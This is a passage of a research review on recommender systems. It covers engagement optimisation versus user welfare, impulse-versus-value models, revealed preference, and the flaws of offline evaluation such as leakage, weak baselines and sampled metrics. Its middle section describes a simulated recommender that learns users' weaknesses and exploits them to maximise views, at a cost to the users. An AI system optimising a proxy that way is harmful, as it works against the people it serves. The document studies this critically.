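In the second row, the overrun is 0.75/0.25 = 3 items, so T is 5 + 3 and S is 5 − 3. In the third and fifth rows, the company sees sessions double from 5 items to 10, but in one the visit has become worthless to the user and in the other it is worth more than twice as much as before. The company can't tell which has happened from session lengths alone. A browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed on the user's behalf would have the same problem if its only data were the user's behaviour.

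Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only a feed's moreishness, the feed with the longest sessions always gives the user zero utility. If the company makes the feed any more moreish, the user quits. The company would see its engagement figures improve steadily and then collapse.

Most changes affect more than one quantity. A funny video, for example, may be both harder to stop watching and more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Utility then rises from 5 to 6 as p increases to 0.5, and falls to zero when p is about 0.9. Session length T rises throughout, from 5 to nearly 14. Some moreishness is good for this user, but a company maximising T would go far past the point where utility is highest.

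According to one of the paper's theorems, if the feed that maximises T is worse for the user than the best available feed, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second can happen even when p is zero and the user never acts on impulse. Suppose someone wants to fix a dripping tap. With two clear videos worth 6 each, T is 2 and S is 10. With a drawn-out series where they need ten videos worth 1.5 each, T is 10 and S is 5. The user is right to keep watching the series if nothing better is on offer, but the company has made their intention take longer to fulfil.

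Engagement is a good target when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If p is never above α, and v is always within β of some typical value v₀, then maximising T costs the user at most:

2βT* + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

T* is the session length on the feed that is best for the user. Suppose α = 0.02, β = 0.05 and v₀ = 2, and the company has two feeds, both with q = 0.8. The first has p = 0 and v = 2.04, which gives T = 5 and S = 5.2. The second has p = 0.02 and v = 2, which gives T = 5.02 and S = 4.98. The company chooses the second because its sessions are slightly longer, and the user loses 0.22, or about 4%. The theorem's upper limit for the loss is 0.54.

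A company therefore needs to know what kind of content it has, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways to find out. It could survey people after their visits and check whether longer sessions go with greater satisfaction. It could check whether fewer people are opening the app while those who remain stay longer. It could also suggest a break, since people who still want more will carry on, while those who were staying only because of System 1 will tend to leave.

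The number of recommendations on the screen also matters, because a longer list helps System 2 find something good but gives System 1 more to react to. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of triggering System 1, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will.

### Why recommending only worthwhile things can fail

Estimating what System 2 values and recommending only that may not solve the problem, as Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) explain in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of them ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

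In their model, every option has an enrichment value, which is what the person gains from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two. For example, someone might give enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation a weight of 0.6.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
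| Good comedy | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Studying for an exam | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |

If the alternative is the other app, recommending only the documentary fails because the person scrolls there instead and gains 1, whereas recommending the comedy would gain them 6. If the alternative is studying, either film would draw the person away from something better, so the system should recommend nothing. Anwar and colleagues prove that a system with the necessary information should choose recommendations that raise the enrichment people are expected to end up with, rather than the enrichment of the recommended items. But a video service has little information about what else each person could be doing, which the system would need to know.

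### Using a rare signal to interpret common ones

Companies have some explicit signals, although people seldom use them. Milli and colleagues based their estimates for Twitter on one of these, the "See less often" button. They treat value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not, and which affects whether people click, reply or linger. The system can then rank items by the probability that V is 1 given everything the person did, without anyone choosing a weight for each action by hand.

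The method connects the hidden variable to the data through an anchor, an action about which the designers are willing to make an assumption. Here they assume that nobody presses the button on something they value. In a simplified example with invented figures, suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and never on the others. If they press it on 0.7% of the notifications they click, then 0.7/2, or 35%, of the clicked notifications had no value to them, and the other 65% had value. If they press it on only 0.14% of the notifications they reply to, 93% of those had value. The button can be useful even if people rarely press it, because the method compares how often they press it after different actions.

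The calculation is wrong if the 2% is wrong. People often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it, so they are more likely to press the button after a click. An early version of the model left this out, and most actions appeared to be evidence that the user did not value the tweet. A click gave a 32% probability that the user valued it, below the model's starting assumption of 50%. Once Milli and colleagues included the link between clicking and pressing the button, the probability after a click rose to 65%. It was 77% for watching a video, 84% for following a link, 93% for replying and 95% for staying for more than 12 seconds.

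These figures come from three days of real notifications, but they depend on strong assumptions. To estimate how people behave when they do or don't value something, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. The order of the actions is therefore more believable than the exact percentages.

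The choice of anchor also determines what "value" means. Pressing "See less often" is a good sign of annoyance, but a person who can't stop watching celebrity gossip may never press it. The method could then give high scores to the content that people regret most. Milli and colleagues checked whether the estimates had a sensible order, and they recommend also comparing them with surveys. They warn that a "favourite" is a poor anchor because it may be a bookmark or a way to end a conversation.

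### Looking at when people come back

Return visits may separate temptation from value better than anything people do during a session. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper by researchers at Meta, start from the idea that a worthwhile visit makes someone more likely to return for a long time, while the pull of an impulsive visit soon fades. They use a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. For each user:

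visit rate = base rate + sum over past visits of [a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)]

Here t is the time since the past visit. On average, impulse triggers a₁ extra visits and utility triggers a₂, and both numbers depend on what the person saw. The effects of impulse and utility fade at rates b₁ and b₂, and b₁ is assumed to be larger.

Suppose each effect triggers 0.3 extra visits, with impulse decaying at b₁ = 2 per day and utility at b₂ = 0.1 per day. One day after a visit, impulse adds about 0.08 to the daily visit rate and utility adds 0.03. After a week, the impulse effect is almost gone, while utility still adds 0.015. If people tend to return within hours of seeing one kind of video but keep returning for weeks after another kind, the system can learn to recommend the second kind. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the timing of visits is enough to separate the two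 effects.

This is more realistic than a model in which people either visit or quit, because visits can gradually become rarer. But the method identifies utility only if impulses fade faster. A bad habit that lasts for months would look like a benefit, and Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. Return visits can also mislead, as any retention measure can, because people keep opening an app they need. The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data, where ranking by estimated utility served the simulated users much better than ranking by engagement.

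### Training the algorithm by refusing what it offers

Some people try to correct a recommender themselves, for example by skipping a song they like so that the service won't play more like it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worthwhile. In his main example, someone opens a music service at work to listen to calm music, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. System 2 decides whether to accept the service's suggestions, but System 1 determines how long the person listens, which is longer when the singer's songs play. The service chooses its suggestions to maximise listening time.

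Shirali gives each listener a "type", which represents their intention during one session, not a permanent taste. The same person may want the singer that evening. The service starts with a guess about the listener's type and updates it whenever the listener accepts or refuses something. If enough of its listeners want calm music, it plays calm music from the start and there is nothing to correct. The difficult case is when most people in the same position would be happy with the singer.

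In that case, a refusal tells the service a lot, because people who want the singer never refuse. The service switches to calm music, and the listener has given up one recommendation's worth of enjoyment to bring this about. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to the listener and the singer 8, and let γ be how much the listener cares about each recommendation compared with the one before it. Always accepting the singer is worth 8/(1 − γ). Refusing once and then hearing calm music is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must satisfy:

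horizon > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

The r values are what each kind of music is worth to the listener. In this example, the horizon must exceed 10/2, or 5 recommendations. If the singer is worth 9, it must exceed 10, and if the singer is worth only 2, it must exceed 1.25. The closer a distraction is in value to what the listener came for, the further ahead the listener must plan to avoid it. Listeners with shorter horizons accept the singer every time, which is the outcome that favours the service.

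A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it takes a little effort. With a small cost c, the condition becomes:

horizon > [r(calm) − (k × r(singer) − c)] / (r(calm) − r(singer))

The fraction k is how long calm music holds the listener divided by how long the singer does. If k and c are both 0.5, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.25. Listeners without the button can reveal their intention only by giving up the singer, but those who press it can still accept the singer up to about half the time.

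The result assumes that listeners know what each kind of music is worth to them, and that the service knows how each type of listener behaves and takes the button into account. It shows how much foresight people would need, but doesn't establish whether they have it, although experiments have found that some users do act strategically. Even listeners who succeed have to do work that the service might have spared them by asking a question at the start of the session.

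### Feedback, and the unknown size of the gap

These models mostly treat people's tastes as fixed. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) considers what happens when recommendations change behaviour and the system then learns from the changed behaviour. Lerman defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between what an algorithm is optimised to predict, which is observable behaviour, and the human goals its predictions are supposed to serve. In her account, the mismatch starts with the data, because quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. The system then shows people more of what provokes these reactions, which gives it more of them to learn from. Across millions of users, this can affect what whole groups see and believe.

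The best evidence Lerman cites for the feedback comes from MusicLab, an experiment in which people listened to unknown artists' songs, ranked by how many earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, and different songs became popular in groups that had started out the same. A song's success was hard to predict from how good people thought it was when they couldn't see its popularity. The experiment supports Lerman's claim about rankings. Her larger claim, that the same process helps explain political polarisation and poor mental health among teenagers, is a conceptual argument without a solved model, and she acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the mental health problems.

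None of this work shows how large the gap is on a real service. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the gap depends on p, q and v, and they leave the values for existing platforms to future research. The overrun is about a ninth of an item per visit when p = 0.1 and nine items when p = 0.9. Both are consistent with the model, but they would justify very different policies. Anwar and colleagues tested their method on simulations and on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, not on a live service. Milli and colleagues had data from a real platform but no independent measure of value to compare with their estimates. To measure the gap, researchers have to compare feeds with what users say they want, as some independent studies have done.

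### From choice to welfare, premise by premise

Even a precise measurement would not determine what a recommender ought to do. The usual justification for recommending from behaviour is a moral argument, although engineers seldom write it out:

1. People choose what they prefer.
2. Satisfying people's preferences makes them better off.
3. Therefore, a system that predicts what people will choose, and offers it to them, makes them better off.

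Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommenders relies on this kind of reasoning without a coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. In their view, the field refers loosely to old economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have since undermined. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, quotes a 1938 warning from Paul Samuelson, the economist who introduced revealed preference, that nothing in his paper touched on the problem of welfare.

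The two-system models reject the first premise. If people sometimes choose what they don't want, a system that relies only on their behaviour will repeat their mistakes. Anwar and colleagues trace this criticism of recommenders to Michael Ekstrand and Martijn Willemsen's *Behaviorism Is Not Enough* (2016), which called for improving recommendations by listening to users.

Edelman adds cases in which nobody is impulsive. A company can misinform people, or make its product necessary for something they could once do without it, as when finding a job comes to require a social media account. People may also buy something only to keep up with their neighbours. In his main example, Janet takes a miserable job because her children would otherwise go hungry. She has chosen carefully, but she wants better options, and it would be odd to conclude from her choice that she prefers miserable jobs.

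The second premise also has problems. A preference can rest on a false belief, as it did for the Amazon shoppers who wanted a flashlight because of its fake ratings. The recommender can also partly create the preference. If months of recommendations have given someone a taste for angry political videos, that taste is weak evidence that the recommendations did any good.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises unless the alternatives include everything else the person could have done, and people consider all of them. Picking the best of ten videos shows only that someone prefers it to the other nine, since going to bed wasn't among the options compared.

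### The objection that this is paternalism

The best defence of revealed preference is that people know their own lives better than a company does. A company that disregards some of their choices replaces their judgement with its own. Edelman acknowledges several advantages of revealed preference. Choices are detailed, they reflect real trade-offs between things people care about, and they cover every part of life. They also let people express themselves without being thoughtful or eloquent, whereas a survey may favour those who are good at describing their values.

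The objection applies to the two-system models. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to treat System 2's preferences as the person's real ones. But someone who comes home exhausted and watches silly videos for an hour may have spent the evening well, even if they say otherwise in a survey the next morning. In the exam example, a company using Anwar and colleagues' method would make its service less appealing because it had concluded that the student should be studying. Many people would not want a video company to decide that for them.

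Edelman replies that people do know best, but that their choices are not conclusive evidence of what they value. He calls a choice "meaningful" if it expresses the person's values, and he identifies such choices by asking what the person was paying attention to while looking for options, and why. For example, someone who tries to be honest with friends because honesty is part of good friendship would not want a clone to do it for them, whereas someone who speaks carefully at work only to avoid being fired would gladly hand over the task. Edelman wants recommenders to count choices of the first kind and discount the second. He admits that this takes more introspection than revealed preference and is much harder to verify, and he doesn't propose interviewing people on the scale a recommender would need.

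The charge of paternalism is much stronger against some remedies than others. A service that guesses what is good for people and acts on the guess is open to the charge, but one that asks people what they want and follows the answer is not, even if the answer conflicts with what they usually click. Ranking by clicks also influences people's judgement, because something has to come first in the feed and the company has chosen to use clicks to decide what. A service can also stop offering something by default and still let people ask for it.

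### Why modelling weakness can be dangerous

A system that tries to correct for people's impulses must first learn what those impulses are. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn that the system could use this knowledge against those people. They also point out that behaviour results from both preferences and irrationalities, and that no amount of behavioural data can separate the two without further assumptions about what people value. The anchor in Milli and colleagues' method and the rule that impulses fade faster are two such assumptions.

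To illustrate the danger, Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 candidates. Each video has five features related to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that work on irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each simulated user has a matching set of ten numbers. The chance that the user watches the whole video is:

e^(−D² − E²)

D is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and E is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. A close match on either makes the user more likely to keep watching, but only a close match on preferences benefits them. The user's reward is 10 − 100D² for watching and zero for doing something else.

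| Recommender | Videos watched in full | Average reward to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows preferences and weaknesses, maximises full views | about 77% | about −2.4 |
| Knows both, picks the video the user would most prefer | about 46% | about +3 |

The two recommenders have the same information, so the difference comes entirely from their objectives. Gorman and Armstrong also simulated recommenders that maximise full views but start with only part of the information. One that starts with only the user's preferences does the least harm at first, then becomes more harmful as it learns the user's weaknesses. One that starts with only the weaknesses exploits them as far as it can, then becomes less harmful as it learns the user's preferences.

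The researchers chose the formula that sets the size of these rewards, so the figures do not estimate the harm on any real service. But the simulation does show a risk in the remedies. Agarwal and colleagues' method produces two profiles of each user, one for what gives the person lasting value and one for what brings them back on impulse. A company could rank by the first to serve its users better, then switch to the second if it were short of traffic at the end of a quarter, without collecting any more data.

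## Offline tests: what they measure and how they have misled

A new recommender usually has to pass an offline test before a company will try it on customers or a conference will publish a paper on it. The test uses records of past behaviour both to train the system and to grade it, so the grade cannot reflect anything about people's intentions that the records leave out. Researchers have also made mistakes in running these tests, so some new methods have appeared to beat older ones that actually perform better.

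### How the standard test works

*Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* (Jannach and Bauer, 2020) describes the records as a grid with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty because users have each rated or bought only a tiny part of a large catalogue. Researchers hide some of the filled cells, train the system on the rest and compare its predictions with what they hid.

If the cells contain star ratings, a common score is the root mean squared error:

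RMSE = √(sum of (predicted rating − actual rating)² ÷ N)

N is the number of hidden ratings. Suppose someone gave three films 5, 3 and 4 stars, and the system predicted 4.5, 3.5 and 3. The errors are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and their squares add up to 1.5. N is 3, so the RMSE is √(1.5 ÷ 3), or about 0.71 stars.

Clicks and purchases come without ratings, so the system ranks items, and researchers check whether the hidden item is near the top of the list. The hit rate at ten is the share of users whose hidden item is among the first ten. Another common measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), gives more credit for higher places. With one hidden item per user, the credit is 1/log₂(1 + position), which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth.

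### What a correct prediction is worth

Suppose a reader owns the first five novels in a detective series, and the test hides her purchase of the sixth. One recommender suggests the sixth novel, and another suggests an author she has never heard of and would have liked even more. The test counts the first suggestion as a hit and the second as a miss, although she needed no help to find the sixth novel. Jannach and Bauer add that a shop can lose a sale when it recommends something the customer would have bought anyway instead of something that would have led to another purchase. Sharma and colleagues' estimate for Amazon suggests that such recommendations may be common.

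The records also depend on what the previous recommender showed. If it filled the homepage with crime novels, customers will have bought a lot of crime novels, and a new system that imitates the old one will score well. A book that nobody saw has no purchases, so recommending it always counts as a mistake. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) argues that researchers test models on finding the items that users somehow found in the past, when the aim should be to find better ones.

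Statisticians can partly correct for this by reweighting the records. If the old system showed a book to 10% of a group of visitors and the new one would show it to 50%, each recorded click on it counts five times. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) describes how to check such estimates, using 39 past live tests of a commercial recommender that had made a few hundred billion recommendations. But reweighting only works for items the old system sometimes showed. If it never showed a book, there are no clicks to reweight. Said and colleagues consider this the core of the problem.

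Neither version of the test accounts for the user's purpose. A system that correctly predicts three hours of rain sounds gets a perfect score regardless of why the listener wanted them.

### The Netflix Prize

The best-known offline test was a public competition. In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million film ratings and offered $1 million to anyone who could reduce the RMSE of its own system, Cinematch, by 10%. Thousands of teams competed over almost three years, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won in 2009. It reduced the RMSE by 10.06%, from 0.9525 to 0.8567, which lowered the typical error by about a tenth of a star.

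Netflix never put the full winning system into service. Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico of Netflix explained on the company's blog in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort. By then many customers were streaming films instead of ordering DVDs, and predicting ratings had become a smaller part of the work. Netflix did adopt two methods from an earlier stage of the contest, but the last few percentage points of improvement, which decided the winner, were worth much less to the company than the first ones.

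RMSE was also an odd target for a service that shows people only a few films, because it counts a half-star error equally for a film at the top of someone's list and for one the service would never recommend to them. Amatriain had also objected in 2011 that RMSE treats the steps between star ratings as equal, a point Said and colleagues revisit. Star ratings give an order, but the step from two stars to three may not mean the same to a viewer as the step from four to five.

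### How Prime Video changed the question

Amazon's Prime Video team learned in 2014 how much the choice of test matters. According to Amazon Science, the team, led by Vijai Mohan, built an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input, in this case a customer's viewing history. The history passed through a middle layer of only 100 nodes, compared with tens of thousands at each end, so the network could not simply copy it and sometimes made mistakes. When the output strongly indicated that a customer had watched a film they had not seen, the team treated that film as a good recommendation.

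The network did worse than both Amazon's item-to-item collaborative filtering and a list of the most popular rentals of the previous two weeks, which was the same for every customer. Mohan suspected a mistake and had the scientists repeat the experiments, but they got the same result. The team concluded that the network might describe a person's overall taste well, but that at any given time most people choose a recent release over a neglected classic in their favourite genre.

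The team then put the viewing records in date order. They trained the network on what customers had watched before a cutoff date, then checked whether those customers watched at least one of its top six recommendations in the following two weeks. The team chose six because the website showed six recommendations beside each title. On this test, the network beat the bestseller list, and it beat item-to-item collaborative filtering by two to one.

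The team changed the training and the test together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The new test is closer to what a viewer wants tonight, and it suits the way the site displays films. But it also counts a hit when someone watches a new release that all their friends are talking about. The two-to-one result measures prediction, and Amazon Science reports no live comparison to show whether customers found more films they liked.

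### Weak opponents

The Prime Video team found that a bestseller list performed better than its network. Many academic researchers have skipped such comparisons, or have compared their new method with older ones that nobody had properly tuned.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 papers on neural recommenders from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They sought the original code and data, writing to the researchers when these were not public, but could reproduce the results of only 7 papers. They then compared those seven neural methods with simple ones, such as recommending items similar to those a person already has, and tuned each simple method by trying 35 settings. Six of the seven neural methods often performed worse than the simple ones.

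On one dataset of product reviews, a neural method placed the hidden item in its top five for 42% of users, while a list of the most popular items, the same for everyone, did so for 54%. The original paper had not included this comparison. Another neural method became a standard baseline for later papers, although simple methods outperformed it on one of its two datasets and a linear model outperformed it on the other. A new system could therefore appear to be an advance because it was compared with a weak baseline.

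The seventh method beat all the simple competitors by 10% to 20% and a well-tuned linear model by up to 5%. The lead over the linear model disappeared on one dataset when Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues measured NDCG with shorter lists. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and Cremonesi, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

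The same has happened with systems meant to take account of users' intentions. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, selected 13 recent papers from leading conferences and journals and managed to run the code for five. For each of the five, at least one traditional method consistently performed better.

One of these models is designed to separate the intentions behind a user's actions, such as shopping for someone else or passing the time. The figures below, from a dataset of Amazon books, give the share of each user's hidden items that a method placed in its top 20.

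| Method | Share of hidden items in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Intent model, as published | 3.9% |
| Intent model, rerun with better settings | 3.8% |
| Similar items (a relative of Amazon's 2003 method) | 5.6% |
| Simple random walk between users and items | 6.8% |

The replications show that the published accuracy figures are poor evidence that these models identify users' intentions better than older methods do. The models infer hidden "intents" from the same clicks and purchases that every other system uses, and nobody asked the users whether the inferences were right. The failures don't mean that intentions are unimportant, because a model could in principle identify people's purposes well and still score no better at predicting the next item.

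### Data from the future

Prime Video's cutoff date prevents another common fault, which is training the system on events that happened after the one it has to predict. Many researchers use a "leave-one-out" test, which hides each person's last action and trains the system on everything else. Suppose Ana's records end in March and Ben's continue until December. When the system predicts Ana's last film, it has already been trained on what Ben watched from April to December, which a live system in March could not have used. That data may show which of March's films later became hits.

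*Time to Split* (2025) identifies leave-one-out as the most popular design in research on sequential recommenders, which use the order of a person's actions. The alternative is a global temporal split, in which all training data come from before a single date and all test data from after it. This removes the leak completely, but researchers still rarely use it in a form that also suits predicting the next item.

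*SplitLight* (2026), which presents a toolkit for checking datasets, reports that a leave-one-out test on the shopping dataset Diginetica exposed 89% of the hidden items to leakage. The effect on a system's score may be large or small, depending on how much the system can learn from the later data.

Shehzad and colleagues found a cruder error in the files for another intent model. For 17,290 of the 23,566 users in a music dataset (73%), the training data included some of the test answers. When they ran the model on these files, one of its accuracy scores was more than twice the published figure. After they removed the duplicates and split the data again, several simple methods beat the model.

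Even a correct split can mislead if researchers look at the test results too early. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found two papers whose code trained a system in repeated rounds and used the test data to choose which round to report, which inflates the score. In a third case, the published test file contained far more popular items than a random selection would. On that file, the new method scored 50% higher than the best simple competitor. On properly random files, it did slightly worse than recommending the most popular films to everyone. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues asked the researchers about the file and received no explanation.

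Large language models have introduced another possible leak. Said and colleagues warn that these models can memorise widely used recommendation datasets, and that memorisation is linked to better results. A model trained on the hidden ratings may reproduce them from memory instead of predicting them.

### Ranking against a small sample

Ranking a whole catalogue for every user takes a lot of computation, so many researchers have ranked the hidden item against a random sample of other items, often 100. Sampling can change which of two recommenders scores higher.

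Suppose a catalogue has 10,000 items. One system always ranks the hidden item 100th. Another ranks it first for half its users and 2,000th for the rest.

| System | True hit rate at ten | Hit rate at ten against 100 sampled items |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100th | 0% | Almost 100% |
| First for half, 2,000th for the rest | 50% | About 50% |

For the first system, 99 of the other 9,999 items rank above the hidden one, so a random sample of 100 contains only about one of them, and the hidden item usually ranks first, second or third against the sample. It misses the top ten only if the sample includes at least ten of those 99 items, which has a chance of less than one in ten million. For the second system's unlucky users, 1,999 items rank above the hidden one. The sample contains about 20 of them, so the hidden item almost always misses the top ten.

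A researcher using the sample would choose the first system, even though it would never show anyone the right item on a ten-item screen. Walid Krichene and Steffen Rendle brought this problem to the field's attention in 2020. They advised researchers to avoid sampled measures where possible and proposed ways to estimate the full result from a sample, according to *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022). That paper describes the earlier estimates as still having major gaps and develops better ones.

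### Comparing the tests with what people say they want

Ranking the full catalogue has a weakness too. If a system places five films above the hidden one, the test counts all five as errors, even if the user would have loved them but never came across them. A random sample leaves out most of those films, so sampling could cancel some of the bias in the records. A difference between the sampled and full results therefore does not by itself show which is more accurate.

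*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) compares ordinary offline tests with an independent standard. Other researchers had asked 51 active users of the film site MovieLens how much they wanted to watch each of a pool of films recommended by several algorithms. Parajuli and colleagues ranked 97 versions of recommendation models by how well they found the films these users were very interested in, then checked whether the offline tests put the models in a similar order.

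They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. For lists of ten films, the best offline test reached a τ of 0.29, so it would pick the better of two models about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For lists of 100 films, the best τ was 0.43, or about 72% of pairs.

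For short lists, the best test used a sample of 1,000 films weighted towards popular ones, but ranking all the films did almost as well, with a τ of 0.26. For long lists, ranking all the films was best. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, and Parajuli and colleagues conclude that no design is best everywhere. Sampling is therefore sometimes defensible, but it does not solve the main problem.

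Two versions of a model trained on star ratings were among the best at finding films the participants wanted to see. The offline test that best matched the participants' judgments overall ranked these versions 38th and 40th, and their highest ranks on any of the tests were 22nd and 23rd. A researcher relying on the usual tests would probably have discarded them.

Fifty-one enthusiasts are a narrow sample, and wanting to watch a film is different from being glad to have watched it. Still, wanting to watch a film is a standard closer to users' own wishes than a record of what they happened to rate, and the usual offline tests agree with that standard only weakly.

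### Comparing the tests with live results

Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez examined whether gains in offline scores matched gains in business results at the travel site Booking.com. They looked at 23 cases in which engineers had tested a new model against one already in use. For each case, they compared the change in the offline score with the change in a business measure, such as the share of visitors who booked, in a randomised live trial. According to Data Science Central's *Surprise*, the correlation was −0.1, so larger gains in offline scores did not tend to come with larger business gains.

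Twenty-three cases are too few to rule out a relationship. By the usual approximation, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.26, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely, but a weak one would fit the data. The new models were also tested against models that had already proved effective, which left less room for improvement than comparing a good system with a bad one would.

*150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of the Booking.com paper, lists several possible reasons for the result. The models may already have produced most of the value they could. Customers may find very accurate predictions unsettling. The old and new versions may also agree too often for a live test to detect a difference. Motohashi (2019) gives an example of such agreement in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, slides about the paper. If the current model is right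 80% of the time, and a new one halves its errors but makes new errors in 5% of cases, the two differ in only about 15% of cases.

The other reason is that clicks are an imperfect proxy for bookings. One model got better at predicting clicks by learning to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was viewing. Customers clicked on these hotels, presumably to compare them, but were overwhelmed by so many near-identical choices and booked less. Bernardi and colleagues concluded that "over-optimizing proxies leads to distracting the user away from their goal".

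Netflix and seven more studies that Jannach and Bauer cite also provide evidence of a gap between offline and live results. Castells and Jannach report that the correlation between offline and live comparisons is often weak or missing.

The best evidence that offline tests can predict live results comes from Amazon's product search. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, compared 114 pairs of ranking models in live tests. They used interleaving, which merges the results of two models into one list for the same shopper and needs far less traffic than an A/B test. The live measure was the number of products people bought. One model was clearly better in 101 pairs, and the best offline measures picked the same winner in 97% of those pairs.

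Three conditions probably helped. Shoppers had typed a query, so the system knew much more about their intentions than a recommender usually does. The researchers replayed about two million real queries soon after people had entered them. Both the offline and live measures counted purchases, whereas an improvement at Booking.com might raise clicks without raising bookings.

How Wang and colleagues defined a good result mattered more than which formula they used. When they counted actual purchases, the offline measures agreed with the live result in 94% to 97% of the clear cases. When they instead estimated the probability of purchase, correcting for the extra attention people give to items near the top, agreement fell to between 66% and 78%. The corrected figure was a worse guide to which model would sell more, even though it sounds like a fairer estimate of what shoppers want. This may be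 only because the corrected figure was noisier.

Other companies can look for offline measures that predict results on their own sites. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, developed a way to do this at the German online shop OTTO. A single model served several groups of customers, with a different balance between offline measures for each group. Wilm and Normann then checked which offline measures rose and fell with clicks, purchases after a click, and units sold, and found significant links with all three.

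Offline tests can therefore predict live results well under some conditions. But the live results at Amazon and OTTO were clicks and sales, and doubts about whether sales show what people want still apply to a test that predicts sales perfectly.

### Why researchers keep using them

Jannach and Bauer call the field's reliance on offline accuracy a McNamara fallacy, the mistake of judging success only by what is easy to count. It is named after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who is said to have relied too heavily on such numbers during the Vietnam War. Jannach and Bauer found that over 92% of 117 papers on recommenders at two major AI conferences in 2018 and 2019 used only offline experiments. The share was still almost three-quarters at the main conference on recommender systems, where organisers explicitly invite research on users.

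Convenience is only part of the reason researchers use offline tests. Few academics have access to a live service with millions of users, as *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) points out. Companies can run only a limited number of live tests. Wang and colleagues' 113 ranking models could form 6,328 pairs, and each live comparison needs a large amount of customer feedback. A live test of a bad model also gives real people bad results. With an offline test, researchers can reject that model before users see its results, and others can repeat the test on the same data.

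In *Recommendations with a Purpose* (2016), Jannach and Adomavicius credit standard tests with giving the field a common vocabulary and a clear set of problems. Because these tests can be repeated, researchers have also been able to find many of the faults in earlier work. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could expose weak comparisons because some researchers had shared their code and data. Outsiders can rarely rerun a company's live experiment in the same way.

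Researchers have made some progress since 2019. The main recommender conference introduced a track for reproducibility papers in 2020. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said, 2026) finds that reproducibility work has improved transparency and documentation but has done little to broaden the range of methods, and that it still relies on a few datasets and algorithms. *RecNextEval* (2026) describes software that releases data to a recommender in date order, so that it cannot learn from later data. The LensKit Codex, which Said and colleagues describe, publishes results for well-tuned standard methods, which should make it harder for a new method to look good by comparison with a poorly tuned one.

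Everyday practice has changed less. In 2019, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could reproduce 39% of the papers they chose, and in 2025, Shehzad and colleagues could run the code for 38% of theirs. The samples are small and cover different kinds of recommender, but they show no sign of improvement. Jannach and Zanker reviewed papers on intent-aware systems and found that only 21 of the 75 that reported offline experiments linked to any code. Said and colleagues add that popular software packages can give significantly different results for the same algorithm, even with matching settings. Most studies report only one run, although changing the random starting point can alter the result.

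Better tools can fix data leaks, weak baselines and misleading samples, but they can't recover people's intentions, which the records don't contain. The Booking.com paper calls offline performance "just a health check", and that is a reasonable use for it. A system that can't predict anything its users did is probably broken, and an offline test can show this before users see the system.

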